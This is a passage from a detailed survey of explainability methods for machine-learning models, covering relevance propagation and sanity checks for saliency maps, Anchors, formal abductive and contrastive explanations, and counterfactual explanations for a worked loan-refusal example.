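When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they show directly that the tag changes the decision. The researchers call such behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

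Finding the tag this way required people to look at heat maps one by one. To speed this up, the team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heat maps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for every picture with a given label.
2. Shrink each map to the same small size, here 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. Completely separate groups produce one eigenvalue of zero each, and slightly overlapping groups produce values near zero, so the position of the first large jump suggests how many groups there are.
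5. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible strategy.

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector model recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other riding equipment. For the network, the largest jump in the eigenvalues came after the first one, which indicates a single group. Sorting the photographs themselves grouped them by colour and composition, so it did not reveal the tag.

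SpRAy also exposed a fault in the network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced a strip of plain blue, and the network had learned to use the strip to identify aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the fault when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes by hand.

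Each artefact usually appears in the same part of the picture, which makes its heat maps easy to group. A misleading cue that could appear anywhere would probably be harder to find with SpRAy. Researchers later extended LRP to models trained without labels, including ones that form clusters or detect anomalies.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They had noticed that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a classifier. In their weight test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, working down from the output, and compared each new heat map with the original. In their label test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared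 its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network has learned.

Sixt and colleagues ran the weight test on many more methods that change the rules of the backward pass. Of these, only DeepLIFT passed.

| Method | Result of the weight test | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Passed | Adebayo and colleagues |
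| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Failed: the maps barely changed | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed: the signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Adebayo and colleagues |
| LRP with only positive contributions | Failed | Sixt and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | Passed | Sixt and colleagues |

The results are mixed because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline. In a picture of a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. An analyst judging by eye could mistake it for a real explanation.

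Sixt and colleagues explain the failure of positive-only LRP mathematically. Passing relevance through a layer multiplies it by a matrix of shares, and if no share is negative, the product of many such matrices approaches one that gives the same pattern for any input. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, the split after five layers is 50.5% to 49.5%. If it starts in the right unit, the split is 49.5% to 50.5%. The map at the bottom therefore hardly depends on the top layers, which produce the label. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

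DeepLIFT avoids this failure because its positive and negative parts influence each other as they propagate back to the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. Basic LRP also avoids the failure, since it is equivalent to gradient times input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that DeepLIFT and methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to scrambled weights.

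The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = −1, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their neural network, has the same convergence problem. The aeroplane maps may therefore have shown what the lower layers responded to in general rather than what counted towards "aeroplane". The finding about the filling still holds, because changing the filling changed the output. The finding about the horse tag is less affected, because the Fisher vector model is not a deep network and the researchers used other rules for it.

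### Objections to the test

Several researchers have argued that a map can fail the weight test for reasons other than ignoring the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who pointed out that integrated gradients passes if the comparison accounts for the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues had already reported this, but they considered a map misleading if it still looked right to the eye.

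The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The plain gradient also passed.

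Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, also argue that the test can give bad maps high scores. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they score well.

They also show that scrambling often leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever the layers above do. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong when they pass through random weights. By their theorem, if one group of units has outputs at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the smaller outputs have only about a 3% chance of matching the larger ones' positive contribution. In one network with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, the scores before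 and after scrambling a layer remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

Binder and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking of methods when they replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 pictures with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified regions that mattered to the score much better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did. Binder and colleagues concede that this test has its own flaw, since the altered pictures are partly implausible.

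They still accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the model, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. This seems right. Passing means little because noise also passes. A failure is more informative when, as with positive-only LRP, the maps also barely differ between labels and there is a mathematical reason for it. Such a map may highlight regions that matter to the network, but it can't show why the network chose one label over another.

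The dispute is unsettled. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps show which information in the input the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each pixel. Sarpong and Commey list failing such checks as the typical fault of methods with modified backward passes. Researchers still use the weight test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change greatly when the weights are scrambled, and takes this as evidence that the maps reflect the model.

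### Relevance in transformers

The original LRP rules are not enough for transformers, which include most language models and many newer image models. The rules assume that a unit adds up separate contributions, but transformers also use attention, which combines information from different words by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input. When 2 is multiplied by 3, arithmetic does not determine how much of the 6 belongs to each factor, because the product would be 0 if either factor were 0.

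In 2022 Ali, Schnake and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers by treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the attention weights and divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. Later methods often build on its rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to measure how much each token matters, with the aim of reducing false statements by models that handle both text and images. *CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to score individual units in multilingual language models and find those that matter for a particular language.

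Other work tries to fill gaps in the method. A transformer receives each token's position as well as its content, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations need to account for the relevance of position too. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which aims to avoid the work of writing new rules for every architecture. It uses the graph of basic operations that deep learning software already records to compute gradients. When an operation can't yet divide its relevance, DynamicLRP postpones the division until the missing values are available. The paper calls this "model-agnostic" because it applies to many architectures, but unlike LIME or Kernel SHAP, it still needs access to the network's internals.

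## Anchors and formal reasons: rules that fix the decision

The refused applicant can learn from an if-then rule that a missed payment was enough for refusal by itself, but not from the numbers that LIME, SHAP and the heat-map methods produce. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that looks for a short rule that the instance satisfies and under which the model almost always makes the same decision.

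Anchors partly corrects LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. In one film review, LIME gave the word "not" a positive coefficient because the review contained "not bad". A reader who applied this to a review with the words "not good" would predict the wrong label. LIME's coefficients hold near the instance, but the explanation doesn't show how far from it they still hold. A rule about "not" and "bad" applies only to texts that contain both words.

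### Precision and coverage

Let D be the distribution from which the method draws perturbations, and D(z|A) the same distribution restricted to perturbations that satisfy the rule A. The quality of a rule depends on two probabilities:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z|A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A), with z drawn from D

Here f is the decision, not the score. A rule that holds for the instance x is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the highest coverage.

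For text, the perturbations keep the words in the rule and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For tables, they keep the features in the rule and sample the rest of the row from real data. For images, they keep some patches and paste another picture over the rest. The resulting images are bizarre, but the network still recognised a beagle in some that showed the dog with a human body or under water.

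Some of the rules exposed faults in the models. When a system that answered questions about a photograph gave the answer "dog", the anchor was the single word "What", and the system still answered "dog" when the question was changed to ask about a floor or a toenail. In a model of reoffending, the conditions of one rule for "re-arrested" included being male and black, so Ribeiro and colleagues judged the model unfair for bail decisions.

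### Rules for the refused applicant

Suppose each of the lender's three facts is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The applicant with all three marks then has these candidate rules, among others:

| Rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.75 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 0.5 |
| High debt | 1 | 0.5 |
| New account | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 1 | 0.25 |

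The lender refuses six of the eight possible files and three of the four with a new account, so knowing that the account is new does not make refusal more likely. "Missed payment" and "high debt" are equally good anchors, but the algorithm returns only one rule. It replaces its current best rule only when another has greater coverage, so the order of the search or a small sampling error determines which reason the applicant is given.

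Precision also depends on who applies. If 96% of files had a missed payment or high debt, the rule with no conditions would have a precision of 0.96 and satisfy the definition at τ = 0.95. The fact that nearly all applicants are refused would then count as a sufficient explanation for a refusal.

### Finding a rule with few queries

Anchors can't test every possible rule, so it builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with the rule that has no conditions, generates every rule that adds one condition, and keeps the most precise candidates.

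The anchors algorithm estimates a rule's precision by running the black box on samples, and a fixed number of samples would be more than some rules need and too few for others. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice of rule as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machine in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws a perturbation that satisfies the rule and checks whether the decision stays the same. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. At every step it samples the rule with the best average so far and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops once the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a set tolerance, here 0.1.

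If the winning rule might be an anchor, the algorithm keeps sampling until the lower bound on the rule's precision rises above τ or the upper bound falls below τ. For "missed payment", every sample is a refusal. If the true precision were 0.95, 59 refusals in a row would have probability 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%, so about 60 samples give roughly 95% confidence that the precision is higher than 0.95. The algorithm needs somewhat more samples because it compares several rules and checks them repeatedly. It drops "new account" early because about a quarter of that rule's samples are grants.

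A search that keeps only one rule at each stage can't undo a bad choice, so the final version keeps ten. It discards any rule whose coverage is below that of the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can't raise coverage. The explanations in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate.

### The comparison with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users who applied each explanation to new cases from three tabular datasets, on income, reoffending and loans, with three models for each. Anchors predicted the model's decision correctly in 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases where its rules applied, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for LIME's formulas, which were applied to every case. But the average anchor for one reoffending model applied to only 1.1% of cases. When the researchers let LIME abstain below a threshold, tuned on the test data to match the precision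 of Anchors, LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine settings and Anchors in four.

They then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and reoffending models, each student looked at ten predictions without explanations and predicted the model's decisions on ten new cases. The student then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and Anchors explanations for the other. The students also predicted a question-answering system's replies about two photographs, with 20 questions before the explanations and 20 after. They were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

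| Task | Explanations seen | Correct when answering: LIME | Correct when answering: Anchors | Share answered: LIME | Share answered: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income | 2 | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Reoffending | 1 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Reoffending | 2 | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| First photograph | – | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
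| Second photograph | – | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Students with Anchors were faster in all six comparisons, and 21 of the 26 preferred it. Their precision was much higher than with LIME in four rows and no higher in two. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives a rough count of correct predictions, which was higher with LIME in every row. After one explanation of the income model, students with LIME got about 61 of every 100 cases right and 28 wrong, while those with Anchors got 43 right and none wrong. Anchors mainly helped people recognise when they did not know what the model would predict, which is valuable if a wrong guess is worse than no guess. The study is stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey because it tested whether people could predict what the model does, but each cell is based on about 13 students.

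Anchors works worst near the boundary between two decisions. The income model gave one person a probability of only 0.57 of earning above $50,000, and the rule for that prediction needed nine conditions, including country, race, age range and occupation. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else and shows little except that almost any change would reverse the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

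### From high probability to proof

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 can still have exceptions. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, used verification software to look for them in three image networks, with 100 pictures for each. They held the pixels in each anchor fixed and let every other pixel vary by at most 1% of its range, or 0.1% for one network. The anchor guaranteed the decision for 25% of the handwritten digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the everyday photographs. These results don't contradict the stated precision, which applies to typical perturbations, because the software searched for the worst one. But a user who took "sufficient" to mean that the anchor guarantees the decision would have been wrong for most of these pictures.

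The literal version is called an abductive explanation, another name for the minimal sufficient reason used in the corrected SHAP scores. Let v be the instance, c its decision and S a set of features. S is sufficient if

f(x) = c for every input x that has the same values as v on S

and it is an abductive explanation if no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee. Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, answers "why not the other decision?" It is a minimal set of features Y for which

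f(x) ≠ c for at least one input x that has the same values as v outside Y

In other words, changing the features in Y can alter the decision, and changing only some of them can't. These are the explanations for three of the lender's applicants:

| Applicant (x1, x2, x3) | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three marks (1, 1, 1) | refuse | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |
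| Only a missed payment (1, 0, 0) | refuse | {x1} | {x1} |
| Clean file (0, 0, 0) | grant | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |

The first row captures the "or" that defeated one-at-a-time removal.

### Two kinds of reason that determine each other

In every row, each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this always holds, and that the full set of either kind determines the full set of the other. They built on a 1980s result about diagnosing faults in systems.

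Suppose S guarantees the decision but shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then changing the features in Y could alter the decision without changing any feature in S, which contradicts the guarantee. Now suppose S shares a feature with every contrastive explanation but does not guarantee the decision. Then some input matches the instance on S and gets a different decision. The features on which the two differ must include a contrastive explanation, but none of them is in S, which is a contradiction. So a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the abductive explanations are the minimal such sets. By the same reasoning, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every abductive explanation.

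A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, a result that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states separately. The new account appears in no explanation of either kind, so it is irrelevant to the refusal in the sense SHAP's critics use.

The duality also helps with computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to collect contrastive explanations and compute the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each than to search for the smallest abductive explanation directly. Computing that set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers can do it in practice.

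A contrastive explanation identifies the features to change but not their new values, and when a feature has many possible values, only some may change the decision. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore define a stronger kind that specifies the new values and lists the features that must stay the same. For the applicant whose only mark is a missed payment, the explanation would be that the lender will grant the loan if the missed payment is cleared and debt stays low, whether or not the account is new.

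### Guarantees over impossible files

"Every input" includes inputs that never occur. Suppose everyone with a new account also has high debt, so every real applicant with a new account is refused. {x3} is still not an abductive explanation, because the formula would grant a loan to an applicant with a new account and no other mark, even though no such applicant exists. In larger models, an explanation may need extra features only to exclude inputs that never occur.

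Several researchers have added constraints, some learned from data, that exclude impossible inputs. In the loan example, this makes {x3} a third abductive explanation, and the only contrastive explanation becomes {x1, x2, x3}, since the applicant can't clear the debt and keep the new account. The explanation {x3} is true of the lender's files, but x3 never causes a refusal in the formula. SHAP involves the same choice, between independent and conditional averaging. Counterfactual methods have a related problem, since they need to choose changes that a person could realistically make.

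### Which reason to report

An instance may have many abductive explanations, and Huang and colleagues note that the number of contrastive ones can grow exponentially with the number of features. Most software reports only one explanation. The usual procedure starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if freeing it could change the prediction. For the applicant with three marks, it can free the missed payment first, because high debt still ensures refusal. It must then keep high debt but can free the new account, which leaves {x2}. If it tries high debt first, it ends with {x1}.

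An applicant who is told only "you had a missed payment" may clear it, apply again and be refused for high debt. The reason was correct, but it wasn't enough for the applicant to know what to do next. The contrastive explanation {x1, x2} or the full list of abductive explanations is better for that purpose.

The order in which features are tested also affects the explanation's length. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which {x2, x3} is minimal, because neither feature is sufficient alone, even though {x1} is a shorter sufficient set. The paper also points out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

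### The cost of a proof

Létoffé and colleagues report that, for several kinds of simpler model, algorithms can find an abductive or contrastive explanation in time that grows only moderately with problem size. Decision trees are the clearest case, since one can check every path. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva obtained explanations efficiently for boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. A lender whose tree-based model uses a few dozen features could therefore realistically give applicants proven reasons.

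Sufficient reasons are much harder to compute for neural networks. Checking whether one set of pixels is sufficient is NP-hard, and the usual procedure makes one such check per pixel. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, as *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) explains. Researchers therefore usually guarantee sufficiency only for inputs in which each free pixel moves slightly from its original value, as in the test of Anchors above.

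Bassan and colleagues speed up the sufficiency checks by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output is a range that contains the original network's output. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, they split some merged units and try again. This cut the average time per picture from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

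Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels in one step. Their method computes a bound on the group's combined effect, because testing pixels separately would miss those that are harmless alone but decisive together, like the missed payment and the high debt. Using it to speed up an exact method made that method faster on all four networks tested and gave shorter explanations on three. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves time by reusing results from earlier checks on the same picture, and returns the smallest sufficient set found so far if time runs out.

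| Source | Network | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Digits, two hidden layers of 10 units | Minimal: 224 of 784 pixels in 14 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Traffic signs, small convolutional network | Minimal: 322 of 1,024 pixels in 138 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | Digits, seven hidden layers of 200 units | Sufficient: 204 of 784 pixels after 100 seconds |
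| Bassan and colleagues | Photographs, about 4.2 million weights | Sufficient: 308 of 1,024 pixels after 1,000 seconds |

These pictures are at most 32 pixels wide, yet the explanations still contain hundreds of pixels. In all of these rows, the free pixels vary by no more than 5% of their range. Allowing more variation can make the smallest sufficient set larger, but not smaller.

On a somewhat deeper network with two residual blocks, exact methods ran out of time or memory. Boumazouza and colleagues' approximate method took about 32 minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics processor and freed fewer than half of the pixels. Its explanations are provably sufficient but may include pixels that don't matter.

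The largest network here classified digits and had about 230,000 ReLU units. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) found that the standard explanation of one digit covered too much of the image to be meaningful. The standard procedure keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever the verifier times out, so a pixel may be there only because a proof took too long. They instead sort pixels into three groups: those proved harmless, those for which the verifier found a change that alters the decision, and those it could not settle. For the same digit, the pixels shown to alter the decision were few and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

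## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant what a successful application would have looked like, whereas the rule "missed payment, therefore refuse" gives only a condition that was enough for the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the input that is closest to the instance but gets a different result, and reporting only how the two differ. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000.

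Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it if it is wrong, or get a better one next time. None of these uses requires the person to know how the model works, so a company can give the explanation without publishing its model.

### Searching for the nearest approved file

Training adjusts a model's weights, whereas counterfactual search keeps them fixed and adjusts the input. To move the instance x to a changed version x′ with a target score y′, Wachter and colleagues solve

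min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and d is the distance from the instance. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the instance. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

For the applicant with all three marks, let d be the number of facts that change, and let the target be 0.4, safely below the lender's threshold of 0.5. The table gives the total penalty for four of the eight files, including the best one at each λ.

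| File (payment, debt, account) | Score | Facts changed | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 0 | **1.25** | 2.5 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 1 | 1.45 | **1.9** | 2.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 2 | 2.05 | 2.1 | **2.2** |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 3 | 3.45 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

At λ = 5, the best file is the original one. At λ = 10, it is the file without the new account, which is closer to the target but which the lender would still refuse. The search reaches (0, 0, 1), which the lender would approve, only when λ is above 12.5. If the search stopped at a smaller λ, the "counterfactual" it returned would not change the decision.

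Trying all the files confirms that no single change reverses the decision, as one-at-a-time removal already showed, and that (0, 0, 1) is the nearer of the two files the lender approves. The explanation is therefore "If you had not recently missed a payment and your debt had not been high, we would have granted the loan." It names the same two facts as the contrastive explanation and omits the new account, even though the account added 0.2 to the score.

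Larger models have too many possible inputs to try each one, so Wachter and colleagues search with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. The search uses the model's slopes, but the person who receives the explanation doesn't need to see inside the model. At our applicant's file, the slopes for the missed payment and the debt are both 0, so they can't guide a search that starts there. Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result, mainly to avoid settling on a poor solution, and this also gets around the flat region.

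### How scaling changes the answer

The nearest input depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to each student's inputs that would have produced an average prediction, which for strong students means a lower one. The table compares each student's actual grade average and exam score with the counterfactual values under three distance measures.

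| Student | Original | Squared differences, unscaled | Squared differences, scaled | Absolute differences, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 (Black) | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9, and white | 3.4, 33.4, and white | 3.3, 33.5, and white |
| 5 (white) | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

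The unscaled distance counts one point of grade average the same as one point on the exam, although grade averages vary much less. Large changes in grades therefore add little to the distance, and the second student's counterfactual has an impossible average of −1.6. Dividing each feature's change by how much that feature varies in the data fixes this.

The last column uses the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend:

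d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Absolute differences also tend to give shorter explanations. With squared differences, one change of 2 units adds 4 to the distance and two changes of 1 unit add 2, so the search tends to spread changes over many features. With absolute differences, both add 2. In the table, the grade average stays the same and only the exam score has to change, along with race for one student.

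This formula doesn't work for most yes-or-no facts. For example, if fewer than half of all applicants have missed a payment, the median and the MAD are both 0, so the formula divides by zero. These facts need another scale, such as the plain count in the loan example.

The search also initially gave race meaningless values such as 0.3, so the researchers ran it once with race fixed at each of the two possible values and kept the closer result. For both Black students in their sample of five, the nearest counterfactual then changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged even though they came from the same network, so a lender can't use one such counterfactual to prove that its model ignores race.

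### When the explanation is no use as advice

The applicant can pay off debt but can't undo a missed payment. If the missed-payment feature stays at 1, the lender refuses all four remaining files. The counterfactual correctly explains the refusal, but the applicant can only reduce the debt and wait until the missed payment no longer counts as recent.

Researchers use *recourse* to mean a change that a person could actually make to reverse a decision. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) search only among actions that the person can take. For a linear classifier, they can also prove when no such action would reverse the decision. Such a proof is useful because a lender may want to reconsider a rule that gives some people no way to qualify.

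An explanation can help someone contest a decision even if they can't use it as advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual shows people which entries in their file to check for errors. Here the applicant would check the payment and debt records, although correcting only one of them would not reverse the refusal.

### Plausible, varied and lasting changes

The nearest approved input may also be very rare. *FACE*, by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020), returns only cases from the data. It links each case to similar ones, favouring links through well-populated regions, and looks for the shortest path from the instance to a case with the desired decision. If the lender's data included no applicant whose only mark was a new account, FACE would skip (0, 0, 1) and return (0, 0, 0), which needs one more change.

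A person may also want more than one option. Wachter and colleagues get several from their random starting points, but nothing ensures that these differ much. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) search for a whole set at once and reward variety. For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, the reward is

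1 − 1/(1 + D)²

which is 0 for identical answers, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.89 at a distance of 2. Variety has limited value for our applicant. The lender's two approved files differ only in the new account, and both require clearing the missed payment and the debt.

The changes considered so far leave the other features as they were, but in practice one change often causes another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a mortgage if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If the two features are independent, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if savings rise by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because savings then rise to $28,000 and 85,000 + 5 · 28,000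 = 225,000. An explanation that ignored this link would give the necessary raise as $25,000, two and a half times the correct figure.

Wachter and colleagues left causal effects out of their counterfactuals because an accurate causal model of variables such as age, weight and number of pregnancies is very hard to build and to explain to a layperson. They also point out that causes don't matter when people use counterfactuals to find errors in their data, since correcting a false payment record doesn't change the debt itself. Their argument is convincing when people want to contest a decision, but weaker when they want advice, because they then need to know what will happen after they act.

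Advice can also fail if the model changes. Suppose the applicant clears both serious marks, but the lender has since retrained its model and a new account adds 0.45 instead of 0.2. The new score for (0, 0, 1) is 0.55, and the lender refuses again. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) presents a method that searches for a change that works even under the worst model within a chosen range around the present one. If that range includes this retrained model, only (0, 0, 0) qualifies. This advice is more secure, but the applicant has to change three facts instead of two, and the extra effort is wasted if the lender never changes its model. A lender could avoid the problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

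These requirements conflict. The closest file is the easiest to reach, but FACE and robust search may both exclude it. Which requirement should take priority depends on whether the person wants to understand the past decision or plan for the next one.

### The same search can fool a classifier

Computer vision researchers were already solving almost the same problem for another purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The DeepFool method looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Wachter and colleagues call adversarial examples counterfactuals "by a different name" and borrow the techniques for finding them.

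The results look different because the methods measure distance differently. Most adversarial methods change very many pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. This change is faithful as an explanation, since it does alter the label, but the viewer cannot use it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered image lies just outside the space of real images. A counterfactual has to come from a world that is possible as well as close, and they thought that researchers would need a better description of real images before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers.

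A counterfactual search on a table of loan data can also find quirks of the model. If the model approves an application when income rises from £30,000 to £30,001 and twenty minor entries shift slightly, the search has probably found one. Limiting the number of changes and requiring them to be plausible makes such answers less likely, but it also risks hiding a real fault that someone auditing the model may want to know about.

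### Who chooses the counterfactual

Under our lender's formula, the applicant has only one nearest approved file. The other lender from the discussion of SHAP adds 0.3 for each of the two serious facts instead of using an "or". Under that formula, clearing any two of the applicant's three marks is enough for approval.

| Marks cleared | New score | Can the applicant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debt | 0.3 | No, the missed payment has already happened |
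| Missed payment and new account | 0.4 | No, for the same reason |
| High debt and new account | 0.4 | Yes, by repaying the debt and keeping the account until it is no longer new |

All three answers are true and equally close. A lender that wants to discourage the applicant from reapplying can pick one of the first two. One that wants to hide its use of a sensitive feature can look for an answer that leaves that feature out. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) object that this freedom gives power to the decision-maker, who may not know what the applicant can or wants to change.

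The problem also occurs outside small constructed cases. *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) reports very high disagreement between 12 methods run on 40 data sets. Someone with several methods to choose from could often pick one whose explanation includes a particular feature, or one whose explanation leaves it out.

Wachter and colleagues propose giving people several different counterfactuals. This helps only if the lender doesn't choose which ones to give. A stricter arrangement would require the distance measure to be fixed before any decision is made and published, or let applicants limit the search to facts they can change. For a small number of yes-or-no facts, the lender could list every minimal set of changes, as the table does. But each additional counterfactual reveals more about the model, so companies have a reason to resist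 giving more.

### Evidence from users

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals are easy to understand and act on, and researchers have built many methods on that assumption without testing it. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users.

Existing tests have mixed results. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 volunteers predict the decisions of a simple AI system. People who saw counterfactuals predicted better than people who saw no explanation, but no better than people who saw ordinary causal explanations of the form "because X". Volunteers were nevertheless more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. They also found explanations about categories easier to use than explanations about quantities,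 although the field's standard example, income, is a quantity.

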